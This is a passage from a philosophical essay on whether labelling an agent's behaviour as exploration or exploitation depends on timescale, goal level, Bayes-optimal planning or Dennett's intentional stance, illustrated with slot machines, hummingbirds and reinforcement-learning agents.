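The label can also change with the length of time an observer considers. A single pull has no pattern, because it takes at least two pulls to switch or to stay. Suppose the player pulls B ten times and then A ninety times. She never switches within each run, so judging by her pattern of behaviour, she seems to exploit first B and then A. Over all hundred pulls, the first ten look like a trial of B. Mehlhorn and colleagues similarly note that choices that look random over a short period can turn out, over a longer one, to follow an elaborate search strategy.

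A trade-off can appear at one timescale but not at another. A shopper who puts off buying a car has, on that day, neither bought a car she knows nor tried another. Over the following month, the delay may turn out to be part of a longer search.

Timescale also affects whether someone has explored enough. Mehlhorn and colleagues cite a model by Edward Vul and others in which gathering too little information for the present choice can be best in the long run. Suppose a person has an hour to make as many good choices as she can. If she spends ten minutes on each and gets nine in ten right, she makes 6 choices and gets about 5 right. If she spends two minutes on each and gets only seven in ten right, she makes 30 choices and gets 21 right. Someone who judged each two-minute choice on its own would say that she explored too little, even though exploring less gave her more good choices over the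 hour.

Exploration and exploitation can also be described at the level of the group. Mehlhorn and colleagues report that in socially foraging species such as ants, some individuals can specialise in exploring and others in exploiting, which reduces the trade-off for the group. In many bird species, some individuals find their own food and others join birds that have already found some. A bird that usually joins others may start looking for food itself when the searchers are away, so its role depends partly on who else is in the flock.

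A group can explore even when none of its members seems to. Suppose ten ants each visit a different tree and return to that same tree every day. Judged by its behaviour, each ant exploits, because it never switches trees. But if an ant that found ripe fruit would recruit the others, their visits also serve as the colony's search across ten trees. If no ant's discovery ever affected another ant, the ants would have ten separate habits and the colony would learn nothing. An observer can count visits at any scale, but her choice of scale doesn't determine whether the colony learns.

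Kwa and colleagues apply Mehlhorn and colleagues' three dimensions to groups of robots, and state that one robot's actions do not characterise the whole group's balance between exploration and exploitation. Engineers often measure this balance by how far apart the robots are. They assume that robots heading for the same area are exploiting shared information, and that robots moving apart or at random are exploring. They can also check each robot's stored state to find its current goal.

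These methods can give different labels even when the measurements are accurate. Suppose two robots move apart because each is heading for a different target it has already located. An engineer who measured the distance between them would say that the group is exploring, but if she examined their stored states, she would say that each robot is exploiting what it knows.

### What remains once the dimension and scale are fixed

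A realist can object that none of these examples makes exploration a matter of opinion. Whether an agent is exploring is a fact once someone specifies the dimension and the scale, just as its velocity is a fact once someone specifies a reference frame. Anyone who counts the first hummingbird's eleven moves will find that it changes clump on two of them.

The objection is right, and it rules out the idea that an observer can make any label correct by choosing to apply it. Mehlhorn and colleagues say only that how exploratory we take behaviour to be depends on the level at which we consider it, which is compatible with there being a correct answer at each level. But the objection does not give us a single answer to whether the bird is exploring. Three dimensions and three patch sizes make nine questions about the same move, and an observer could answer all nine correctly and still have no reason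 to prefer one.

The bird's behavior might give us a reason to prefer one level of description. Mehlhorn and colleagues describe Eric Charnov's *marginal value theorem*, by which a forager should leave a patch as soon as the reward it expects there falls below the average for the whole environment. Suppose a clump would yield 10, 8, 6 and then 4 units of nectar in successive minutes, and the average for the environment, including time spent flying, is 5 units per minute. The bird should leave after the third minute. If birds left clumps when this rule predicted, but no such rule predicted when they left single flowers or meadows, that would be some evidence that the clump is the unit that matters to the bird.

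This kind of evidence could show that some scales suit an animal better than others. Mehlhorn and colleagues cite research which found that different species select their habitat at different scales, and that results from one scale do not simply carry over to another. A scale can therefore be something researchers discover about a species.

Even if the right scale were found, an observer would still have to choose whether to classify behaviour by its pattern or by its expected value. Mehlhorn and colleagues treat leaving a patch under Charnov's rule as a move from exploitation to exploration, which fits the pattern of behaviour. But a bird that leaves because it expects more nectar elsewhere is choosing the option it estimates to be better, so by value it is still exploiting.

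### Levels in the agent's own goals

In *Reaching Into the Unknown*, Gozli and Dolcini (2018) propose a way to set the level of description without leaving the choice to the observer, which is to locate the levels in the agent's own goals. Someone who flips a switch may also be turning on a lamp, brightening a room and making it easier to read. These all describe one action, and they range from a hand movement to what the person wants the light for. Gozli and Dolcini call goals closer to bodily movement low-level and more distant ones high-level. The terms are relative, so turning on the lamp is a higher goal than flipping the switch but a lower one than making it easier to read.

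Gozli and Dolcini developed this account to oppose the idea that exploring means acting without a goal. One of their examples is a series of experiments in which people moved a dot around a screen. In the "goal" condition, people tried to hit a square with the dot, and in the "no-goal" condition, they moved it in any direction they wished. Gozli and Dolcini argue that people in the second condition still had the goal of moving the dot. The condition seems to lack a goal only because researchers tend to look for goals at a level that outsiders can easily recognise, such as hitting a target.

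On this account, an agent explores when it has control at a low level but lacks either the ability or the intention to bring about a specific high-level goal. A person who walks home from work by a new route uses familiar skills to walk and turn corners. She will get home, but she also has a vague aim, such as finding something interesting on the way. If she discovers a café, stopping there may become a specific goal on later walks. A person who is lost can also be exploring, because she has a specific destination but is unable to reach it. The same is true of someone out for a stroll, who may be able to reach a destination but has none in mind.

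This account explains well why a slip of the hand does not count as exploration. The player whose hand slips on the way to A has no goal of pulling B, so her pull is not an action of the relevant kind. When she pulls B on purpose, she controls which machine she pulls, though she does not know how often it will pay. She has a specific high-level goal, to win money, but does not know how pulling B serves it. She cannot control the next result from A either, but she does know its odds.

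Mehlhorn and colleagues would say that taking the new route home is exploitation at the level of steps and exploration at the level of routes, and that researchers decide which level to consider. Gozli and Dolcini include both levels in one account of the walker, in which she has settled how to move but not exactly what she is looking for. An observer who considered only her steps would miss part of what she was doing. If she really has these goals, then which of them are specific and which are open is a fact about her.

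That still may not give us one right level. Three of the walker's goals, from lowest to highest, are to take each step, to find something new and to get home. The lowest and highest are specific and she has the means to achieve them, so only the middle goal is open. She is exploiting if we relate her steps to getting home, but exploring if we relate them to finding something new. Gozli and Dolcini show only two levels in their diagrams, for simplicity, and say in a caption that the result of exploring can depend on the level at which "we conceive of the states". So which goals the walker has can be a fact about her, but anyone who wants one label for the whole walk must still say which goals it refers to.

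### Goals that an observer has to infer

Many agents, unlike the walker, cannot tell us what they were trying to do, so an observer has to infer the goals that were supposed to determine the level of description.

Robots are a comparatively easy case, because engineers can read what a robot has stored. They might find a low-level goal in its memory, such as an instruction to go to cell 14 of a map, where that cell is marked as unvisited. But the reason for mapping the area may exist only in the engineer's plans, much as the purpose of the random step in epsilon-greedy may be only the programmer's. The robot's trip has a high-level goal if we include the engineer's reason, but may have none otherwise. Gozli and Dolcini also define control as an agent's awareness of how its movements lead to outcomes. A robot may have no awareness, so someone would have to decide whether a stored map is an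 adequate substitute.

The hummingbird that visited every flower in a clump before going on to the next has no instructions that anyone can read, so observers can attribute different goals to it. One might say that it follows a regular round, emptying each clump in turn. Its goals would then be specific at every level, and it would be exploiting throughout. Another might say that it is comparing clumps to find the richest, so its move to the second clump is exploratory. A third might say that its only goal is to reach the nearest flower it has not yet visited. It would then have no goals about clumps, and would finish each one only because the flowers in it are close together.

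All three accounts fit the twelve visits. The observers were supposed to use the bird's goals to find the right level, but each had to assume a level to say what the goals are. The first two assumed that clumps matter to the bird, and the third assumed that only flowers do.

A researcher could test the observers' accounts by experiment. She could rearrange potted flowers so that the nearest unvisited one was often in another clump. A bird that always went to the nearest flower would then start to cross between clumps, so if it did not, the third observer would be wrong. She could also make the second clump much richer than the others and refill it each day. A bird that was comparing clumps should come to spend more time there, while one that followed a fixed round should keep going on to the third clump. The observers' accounts are therefore not arbitrary, because experiments could show each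 of them to be wrong.

Such tests can compare only the accounts that someone has thought of. Two different sets of goals might predict the same flights in every meadow a researcher could plant, even if the move to the second clump was exploratory under one set and not under the other. Gozli and Dolcini's supporters would need further evidence, perhaps from the bird's brain, to insist that only one set was really the bird's.

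## The view that an ideal planner has only one aim

Observers had to infer the hummingbird's goal, but we can stipulate that the player at the two machines wants to win as much as possible over all her remaining pulls and never miscalculates. She then follows the best plan on every pull, and if that plan begins with the unfamiliar machine, she doesn't need a separate motive to learn in order to try it.

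### Planning over beliefs

A planner normally starts from the current state of the world and works out where each action would lead. In chess, the state is the position on the board. Pulling one of the two slot machines doesn't change the machines, but it can change what the player believes, so the planner treats her beliefs as part of the state.

Her belief about machine B depends only on its record of *w* wins in *n* pulls. If she pulls B, the record grows by one pull and perhaps one win, and her current belief gives the probability of each result. If she pulls A, the record stays as it was. Let *p* be B's value estimate, (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and let *V*ₖ(*w*, *n*) be the most she can expect to win when she has *k* pulls left. Then *V*ₖ(*w*, *n*) is the larger of these two numbers:

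- if she pulls A: 0.52 + *V*ₖ₋₁(*w*, *n*)
- if she pulls B: *p* + *p* × *V*ₖ₋₁(*w* + 1, *n* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *V*ₖ₋₁(*w*, *n* + 1)

This is a Bellman equation. The player solves it backwards from the end, where *V*₀ is zero because she has no pulls left. The line for B adds her expected winnings on this pull to her expected later winnings, with one term for the case where the pull pays and another for the case where it does not. It has no bonus for uncertainty and no random step. Information matters only because a different record may lead her to a better choice later.

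Researchers call a policy *Bayes-optimal* if it solves an equation of this kind. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) traces the approach to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959 and by Duff in 2002. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed a similar idea, which he called dual control. When a system is not fully understood, its controller has to steer it well and also experiment with it. Feldbaum showed that working backwards could in principle find the best way to do both. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of racing on a track that may be slippery. The best plan includes braking a few times at first to find out, even though this slows the first run.

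### The two machines with two pulls left

On her last pull, as before, the player should take A. Now suppose she has two pulls left and has never tried B. If she starts with A, she learns nothing, so she should take A again, for a total of 1.04. If she starts with B, she expects 0.5 from that pull. Half the time it pays, B's estimate rises to 0.667, and she stays with it. The other half of the time it fails, B's estimate falls to 0.333, and she switches to A. Her expected total is

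0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 1.093

so she should start with B. That choice is not greedy by the estimates for a single pull, where A leads by 0.52 to 0.50. It is greedy by the values for two pulls, where B leads by 1.093 to 1.04. Both pairs of numbers are correct, and both are forecasts of reward. In the case of UCB, a realist could answer that the program never used its index to predict a payoff. That answer is not available here, because 1.093 is exactly what the player expects to win.

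The advantage of 0.053 also splits into two parts. Starting with B lowers her expected payoff on the first pull by 0.020. It raises her expected payoff on the second by 0.073, because half the time B succeeds and she plays it again, with an expected payoff of 0.667 instead of A's 0.52. If B fails, she plays A, as she would have done anyway, so a failure adds nothing to the gain.

### Comparing an option with a sure thing

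With two pulls left, the player should start with B if A pays with a probability below 0.556. With three pulls left, this break-even point rises to 0.591. The *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins, is the same kind of break-even point for a player who has no fixed last pull and values each reward a little less the longer she has to wait for it. Goel's lecture notes define it using a "reference machine" like A, whose payoff probability is known. The index of an uncertain machine is the reference machine's payoff probability at which the player would not mind which of the two she played.

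Suppose the player values a reward on the next pull at 75 per cent of a reward now. *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry, reprints some values Gittins calculated for this case. An untried machine like B has an index of 0.6211, above A's 0.52, so she starts with B. The glossary lists this value under one win and one loss because the calculation counts the uniform starting belief as one of each. If B loses on the first pull, its index drops to 0.4256 and she moves to A for good. If B wins once and then loses once, its estimated value returns to 0.5, but its index is 0.576, so she pulls it again.

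Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, use a puzzle about boxes to show that looking one step ahead is not enough. An agent has an open box containing 10 and can pay 1 each to open two others, but it can keep the contents of only one box. Box 1 contains 14 with probability one half, box 2 contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1, which improves its expected result by 1, against 0.6 for box 2. But because it can open the other box if the first is empty, it should start with box 2, which gives an expected result of 11.4, against 11.3 for starting with box 1. The Gittins indices are 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so an agent that always chooses the box with the highest index correctly starts with box 2. Scully and Terenin describe the best policy as greedy, but with respect to a subtler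 objective than immediate improvement.

B's index of 0.6211 is 0.121 higher than its value estimate, although no step of the calculation adds a bonus to an estimate. A realist might still call the difference an exploration bonus, and it does behave like one. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that for a very patient agent, the Gittins index is almost the same as an upper confidence bound. So two programs could rank options in nearly the same way although only one has a separate term for uncertainty, and only that program would contain something for the removal test to remove.

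### No dilemma, but still exploration

In *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) conclude from this kind of planning that Bayesian agents do not face an exploration/exploitation dilemma at all, and they call the dilemma a "pathology" of other methods. They base this on the conditionality principle, by which a decision should never depend on data that the agent has not observed. An agent cannot simply follow the best policy for the true environment, because it does not know which environment it is in. If B pays with probability 0.6, the best policy is always to pull B, and if B pays with probability 0.4, it is always to pull A. The player does not know which is the case, but before every pull she can work out what is best on average, given what she has seen.

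The claim is correct if it means only that the player has no unresolved conflict, but she may still explore. A driver who calculates that she will run out of petrol unless she leaves the motorway faces no dilemma, but she still makes a detour to get petrol. Fellows and colleagues would probably agree, since they also call Bayes-optimal policies a "gold standard for exploration". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly says that the Bayes-optimal agent "performs optimal Bayesian exploration".

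*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example in which one action always yields 1, several others always yield slightly less, and one unknown action yields either 2 every time or −2 every time. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the unknown action yields 0 on average, which makes it the worst choice for an agent with one turn. But an agent with ten turns should try it at once. If it yields 2, the agent keeps choosing it and collects 20, and if it yields −2, the agent switches to the action that yields 1 and ends with 7. The average is 13.5, against 10 for an agent that never tries it. The agent that tries it has only one aim, but it would be strange to deny that its first move was exploratory.

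To avoid the dilemma, the planner must also be able to calculate the best plan. O'Donoghue and colleagues could solve their example exactly only because it is simple, and they note that the number of possible futures usually grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. With ten untried machines instead of one, the player could have any of about 69 billion records after 20 pulls. The Gittins index avoids this problem by rating each machine separately, but it works only in special cases, such as when playing one machine reveals nothing about the others. Most real agents therefore use shortcuts such as Thompson sampling, and somebody has to decide how much the shortcut should explore.

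An ideal planner may also stop learning while it is still wrong. When the player with the 75 per cent discount abandons B after one failure, B still has a 23 per cent chance of being the better machine, and she will never find out whether it is. She is right to leave, given her beliefs and impatience. The problem is worse when an agent starts out convinced that some action would be catastrophic, because it never tries the action and so never gets evidence against the belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls such beliefs dogmatic and notes that exploring for the sake of later reward is often not enough to overcome them.

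Some designers have responded by adding a second aim. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes BayesExp, a program that normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy but switches to seeking information for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount. This guarantees that its choices eventually become close to the best possible in a wide range of environments. A planner with a single aim may lack that guarantee, so whether one aim is enough depends on what we want the agent to achieve.

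### How much of the value is information?

A realist could say that the planner's exploration is real and measurable. In the two-pull problem, information was worth 0.073, and the planner gave up 0.020 to get it. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly describes the optimal policy as selecting actions both for the reward they yield and for the information they provide, which the agent can use to get more reward.

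Some programs calculate such a figure and use it to choose. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) compares the reward a program expects to lose by trying an action that looks worse with the reward it expects to gain from learning exactly how good that action is. If somebody told the player B's true probability before her last pull, she would gain 0.115 on average. This is the most she could gain on average from any information about B, and a single pull of B gives her 0.073 of it.

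But to say what information is worth, we have to compare the player with one who lacks it, and we can define that second player in more than one way. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, points out that people agree the Bayes-optimal policy trades off exploration and exploitation, but that it is not obvious which alternative action or policy they are comparing it with.

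With two pulls left the choice makes little difference, but with three it does. Starting with B is then worth 1.690, and starting with A is worth 1.613, because the player can still try B on the next pull. We could ask how well she would do if she never saw the result of the first pull but saw the others as usual, or if she never saw any results. The table shows the value of information under each comparison.

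| What the player does not see | Information value of starting with B | Information value of starting with A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of the first pull | 0.097 | 0 | 0.097 |
| Any result | 0.150 | 0.053 | 0.097 |

In the bottom row, starting with A has an information value of 0.053. She can learn nothing from A itself, but she could still learn from B afterwards. Wei uses a different comparison, with a planner who sees every result but never takes this into account when planning. That planner would choose A three times and expect 1.56, so information is worth 0.130 on this measure.

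The last column of the table is the same in both rows, as it is in any bandit problem where pulls change only the player's beliefs. So we can say that starting with B has an informational advantage of 0.097 over starting with A without specifying how many later results we are hiding, just as we can say that the two trains collide without specifying a frame of reference.

This view does not hold in general. The blog post *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* considers an agent in a three-by-three grid that starts at the top centre, between two possible goals. One goal gives a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 10, and the agent can find out which is which only by going to the bottom centre. The best plan is to move away from both goals to find out, then return to the one with the reward.

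If we hide only what the agent observes after its first step, the step down has no information value, because there is nothing to see on the middle square. If we hide all observations, the post estimates its information value at 4.5, but a step up also has an information value of 4.1, since the agent could still look later. The agent walks down only to learn, which is a very clear case of exploration, yet the first method, a reasonable way to measure the value of information, assigns no value to this step.

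The post favors hiding all observations for this reason. That seems sensible, but it is a choice about how to measure, much like choosing what should replace the part that the realist removes. Once someone has made that choice, the figure is a fact about the agent's beliefs, reward and possible plans.

The post also shows that one action can have both kinds of value. In another of its grids, an agent has to visit three corners to find out which one holds the reward. Each corner is worth visiting both because the reward may be there and because the agent will learn whether it is. The post therefore treats the two values as separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale.

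### Writing information into the goal

The ideal planner values information only for the reward it will bring. In *active inference*, an approach to behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, the agent's objective has an explicit term for information. The agent scores an action by adding its "pragmatic value", which is high if the agent expects to observe what it prefers, and its "epistemic value", the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to change.

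Wei compares an agent of this kind with the ideal planner. The standard version of the agent plans as if later observations would never change its beliefs, so its reward term alone would never lead it to gather information. The added term partly makes up for this. Wei proves that it lowers the upper limit on how much reward the agent can lose compared with the ideal planner, though this does not mean that the agent always loses less. The proof relies on several assumptions, including that the agent's preference for reward is strong enough to keep information from distracting it.

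The two machines show why the added term is only an approximation. Suppose the player multiplies the 0.19 units of information from her first pull of B by a fixed weight and adds the result to the reward she expects. If the weight is above about 0.10, the information makes up for the 0.020 she gives up, and she pulls B. This is the right choice with two pulls left. But with one pull left, she makes the same calculation and pulls B again, when the information can no longer help her. If the weight is below about 0.10, she gets the last pull right but the earlier one wrong, so no single weight works for both.

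A more elaborate version, called sophisticated active inference, does take future changes of belief into account. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that, when reward outweighs everything else and the agent's inferences are exact, the standard version maximizes reward only one step ahead, whereas the sophisticated version does so over any finite number of steps. Under those conditions, the sophisticated agent is the ideal planner, and the information term doesn't affect its choices. If the term still affects them, the agent values information beyond its use for getting reward. Such an agent differs from the ideal planner, and it would show this by pulling B on its last turn.

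It is less clear that the agent has two aims. Wei notes that the same total can be rearranged into a "risk" term for how far the agent's expected observations differ from its preferred ones, and an "ambiguity" term for how unclear those observations are likely to be. Neither term measures information gained. The agent makes the same choices under both descriptions, so an information term in the formula does not show that it has a separate motive to explore.

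### A network trained only for reward

Ideal planners do not exist outside simple problems, so it matters whether the same thing can happen in an agent that learns from experience. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts tested whether a neural network would explore if they trained it only to maximize reward, with no bonus for novelty and no deliberate randomness in its choices. They expected this to require three conditions:

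- the environment repeats itself, so that information stays useful
- the agent remembers what happened earlier
- training gives a choice credit for rewards that come later

Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned a small Llama language model to read a history of actions and rewards and predict the value of each action. In one task, the model chose among three arms, each of which either gave a reward or did not. The reward probabilities stayed the same for a block of episodes, each a single pull, and then changed without warning. Rentschler and Roberts varied the average block length and scored the agent on a scale where 0 is the average result of choosing at random and 1 is the result of always choosing the best arm.

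| Average episodes in a block | Trained network | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 |

The network's score also depended on its memory, but did not fall steadily as memory shrank. With blocks of 30 episodes, it scored 0.704 with a memory of 1,024 tokens (the units that make up its history), 0.792 with 256 and 0.547 with 64. With 32 it scored −0.052, no better than chance. In a second task, crossing a grid with holes in it, the score had already fallen from 0.670 to 0.120 at 256 tokens.

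Rentschler and Roberts removed the third condition by training the network to maximize reward only in the current episode, with results they did not expect. The network did about as well as before on the three arms. On the grid, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, which is still far above chance.

### Does a high score show exploration?

Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions to acquire information. But they measure it mainly by total reward, reasoning that agents that explore find better strategies and earn more.

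This measure can miss exploration that does not increase reward. When every block lasts one episode, whatever the agent learns is out of date by the next pull, so no strategy can beat chance. Thompson sampling also scored at chance in this condition, although its rule for exploring had not changed. The network's score of 0.043 therefore does not show that it had stopped exploring. The measure could also miss exploration by an agent that tries every arm but has too short a memory to retain the results.

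A player can also score well without exploring in the textbook's sense. Suppose she faces three untried machines, each equally likely to have any payoff probability from 0 to 1, and always plays the one with the highest estimate. She stays with a machine that pays and leaves one that fails, because its estimate has dropped below the 0.5 she gives to the others. Over three pulls she would score 0.28 on the same scale. The network scored 0.325 when blocks averaged three episodes, so it might have earned most of that score by learning from whatever happened, without sacrificing any immediate reward.

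The scores at longer block lengths are harder to explain in this way. Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where the network went on the grid, and they report that it visited a broad range of squares early in a block and later concentrated on routes to the goal. Their figures for one grid support this only moderately, since the network spent 85 per cent of its time in the first three episodes on the starting square and one adjacent square. They mention that it sometimes wasted time walking into walls.

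A more direct test would offer the network a choice between an arm with a well-established record and an untried one, and vary how long blocks usually last. An ideal planner would take the untried arm when enough pulls were likely to remain, and the familiar arm otherwise. If the network did the same, it would be giving up immediate reward only when the information was worth it.

The network trained to maximize reward only in the current episode could not have been following such a plan, since later rewards counted for nothing in its training. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that its predictions varied as if it were drawing them at random from a range of plausible values, which would make its choices resemble Thompson sampling. They acknowledge that they have not shown this theoretically. If they are right, the network's variability served to gather information, but the aim of maximizing total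 reward does not explain that variability. The third view describes agents that explore because the best plan includes exploration, and this network would be exploring for another reason.

Rentschler and Roberts also relied on some exploration. They trained the network on records of actions that a program had chosen uniformly at random. The network had no incentive to explore, but it learned from data deliberately collected to cover all the options.

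An agent that has to collect its own data can fail at this stage. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes a bandit problem in which one arm is better than the average of the others but is not the best. Early in training, the agent cannot yet use what it finds, so trying the other arms only lowers its total reward. Training for total reward then teaches it to stay with the familiar arm, and it never learns to exploit well enough for exploration to increase its reward. An ideal planner with the same objective would avoid this problem because it would already know how to use the information.

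Designers can avoid the problem by changing which rewards count. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes a system that makes several attempts at a search task, some of which its designers can mark as exploration. The system earns no reward for those attempts in training, but it can use what it found in them to do better in the attempts that count. It still has a single objective, the total reward from the remaining attempts. The designers decide which attempts to call exploration before the system has done anything.

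## Exploration seen from the intentional stance

The designers of that search system ran the training, so they could decide in advance which attempts to call exploration. An outside observer instead has to find a description that fits what the agent does. How much choice she has depends on what kind of facts beliefs and desires are.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that beliefs are perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect them only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour, and can confirm them only by seeing how well the strategy works. His position draws on two views that philosophers usually treat as incompatible. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, a fact inside a person about which outsiders can only make good guesses, while interpretationists compare it to having style, which depends on the observer's interests.

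### One pull from three stances

Suppose the player is now a robot that runs the UCB rule from the earlier example. B failed on its first four turns, the robot moved to A, and on turn 8 it pulled B again. Dennett describes three strategies for predicting such a pull.

An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts what the robot will do from the laws of physics and what the robot is made of. She traces the currents from its memory to the motor in its arm and works out that the arm will move to the left. Physicists assume that this would always work in principle, but for anything complicated it is too laborious to be practical.

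From the *design stance*, she ignores the materials and assumes the robot will do what it was built to do. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. Likewise, someone who knows the UCB rule can see that B's index has reached 0.53, above A's 0.52, and predict that the robot will pull B. If the robot has a loose wire, the prediction fails and she has to go back to the physics.

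From the *intentional stance*, she treats the robot as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it has observed, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act accordingly. The robot has seen B fail four times, so it ought to believe that B is probably, but not certainly, the worse machine. It wants to win. She might then say that it pulled B again to check that it had not given up on B too soon.

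Of the three descriptions, only the intentional one presents the robot as acting in order to learn. The intentional stance starts by assuming perfect rationality, but a perfectly rational player who left B on turn 5 would not return to it on turn 8, because her pulls of A have taught her nothing about B and she has fewer turns left to use anything she learns. The observer therefore has to adjust the description, and can say that the robot is overcautious, or that it is rational but suspects that B may have changed in the meantime. The pull is a check on B either way, but the two accounts attribute different beliefs to the robot.

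Dennett accepts that such questions may have no answer. He thinks there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs people have when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. He denies that this makes belief subjective, because there are objective facts about when and why the intentional strategy fails.

### What the Martians miss

Anyone can apply the intentional stance to anything, which makes it look too easy. Dennett gives the example of treating a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. We could likewise call the lectern an exploiter that stays in the best spot it has found. Dennett replies that ascribing these beliefs and desires gives us no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs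 to fit.

A harder objection is that we may need the intentional stance only because we cannot predict behavior from physics. Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett the case of Martians who can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. If the Martians don't need to attribute beliefs to us, perhaps our beliefs exist only in the descriptions of less capable observers.

Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss a pattern that is there whether or not they care to see it. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in the same way. As Dennett puts it, "The decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", but how well the stance works is not up to the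 observer.

The same reasoning applies to exploration. A woman who wants to know how often B pays can pull it, ask the last person who played it, or look inside its coin box. These acts have almost nothing in common physically, but after any of them she would behave in much the same way, playing B if the news was good and A if it was bad. A Martian might predict the movement of her arm without seeing that asking the last player would have worked as well. It would then have missed what made the pull exploratory.

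The UCB robot shows much less of this pattern. If someone opened B's coin box in front of it, it would still go back to B on schedule, because its bonus depends only on the turn number and its own count of pulls. Dennett makes a similar point about a thermostat, which has so few links to the world that the same device could control the water level in a tank. As engineers gave the thermostat more ways to sense temperature and act on it, interpreting the device as being about anything else would become harder. Saying that the robot aims to learn is not wrong, but it supports few predictions beyond those of the UCB rule.

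Some things look exploratory but support even fewer predictions. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field, and the spheres assembled into snakes. When a snake picked up a plastic bead, it began to swim erratically, collecting loose spheres, growing and speeding up. In *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, beim Graben (2018) describes the snake as exploring its environment and finds it almost impossible not to see the snakes as hungry predators, although physicists understand the forces completely. He is right that knowing the physics does not prevent anyone from taking the intentional stance. But by Dennett's test, describing a snake as "exploring" should let us predict something that "drifting and growing" does not, such as that it will search differently after finding a rich patch of spheres. Erratic swimming alone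 gives us no reason to expect that.

### When exploration is a real pattern

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact test. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His examples are pictures of alternating black and white bars, printed as ten rows of ninety dots with different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one for each. A pattern allows a shorter message, such as "bars ten dots wide, with the following exceptions". With 1 per cent of the dots wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits. With 25 per cent wrong it takes about 730, and with half of them wrong the message is no shorter than the full list.

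We can apply this to the robot's first hundred turns. If B never pays, the UCB rule sends the robot to B on turns 1 to 4, 8, 18 and 43, and to A on all the others. Listing every choice takes 100 bits. Suppose two observers, named Jones and Brown after a pair in Dennett's paper, each look for a shorter description.

Jones says that the robot prefers A, with some noise. He needs about 41 bits, 7 to say how many exceptions there are and 34 to say where they fall, so his pattern is real. Brown says that the robot keeps checking on B, at longer and longer intervals. If he knows the exact rule he needs no list of exceptions, though he has to state the rule, and for a single run of a hundred turns that may cost more than it saves. Over a thousand runs with different machines, Jones's exceptions pile up while Brown's rule stays the same length. Even without the rule, Brown can predict after turn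 43 that there will be another check, and that it will be more than 25 turns away. (It comes on turn 108.)

So exploration is a real pattern in this record if some description predicts the returns to B better than Jones's does, and noise if none does. But Jones has not made a mistake. In Dennett's version the two men bet on what comes next, and Jones, whose system is simpler and sloppier, may make as much money as Brown by placing more bets. Dennett thinks they may have no ground for calling one pattern the true one. He also allows that two people could interpret the same woman differently, disagree about some of her most important decisions, and still predict her behavior equally well overall. There would then be two real patterns, and the observer would choose between them.

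There is more evidence in the robot's case. Jones could improve his account by adding that the robot misfires on turns 8, 18 and 43. But if B had paid once in its first four pulls, the robot would have stayed with B on turn 5, so Jones would need a different list of misfires for every possible record of B's payouts. Together, those lists would be equivalent to Brown's rule, stated in different terms.

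*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' actual practice undermines Dennett's treatment of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour. If that is right, we may be wrong to judge a description of someone as exploring by whether it is shorter than a full list of her behaviour. We would still have reason to prefer the description if it better predicted what she will do next.

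### The argument from frames

Dennett thinks that the patterns are objective even though an observer must take a stance to see them. A sceptic can use some of the same materials to argue that exploration is always relative to a frame:

1. To call an act exploratory is to ascribe to the agent some uncertainty and an aim of reducing it.
2. Such ascriptions hold only relative to a frame.
3. So an act is exploratory only relative to a frame.

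The opening premise fits directed exploration well. If the player pulls B because it is informative, there must be something she does not know and wants to find out. But the premise does not fit random exploration, because an epsilon-greedy program's random step has no aim. Anyone who keeps the premise must say either that the program never explores or that the aim belongs to the programmer rather than the agent.

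An observer can also find random exploration in a record without ascribing any aim. A list of the exact turns on which a random step sent the program to B is hard to shorten. But The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a discussion of one of Dennett's books, points out that randomness is easy to compress if we want to reproduce only the statistics. "B on 5 per cent of turns, at random" is a very short, good description, but it fits a player whose hand slips on 5 per cent of turns equally well. An observer could tell the two apart by checking whether the rate rises when there is more to learn, or by finding out which mechanism produced the pulls, and neither test requires the agent to have an aim.

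The argument therefore covers at most directed exploration, and there it depends on whether uncertainty and aims really are relative to a frame.

### Four conditions for being an agent

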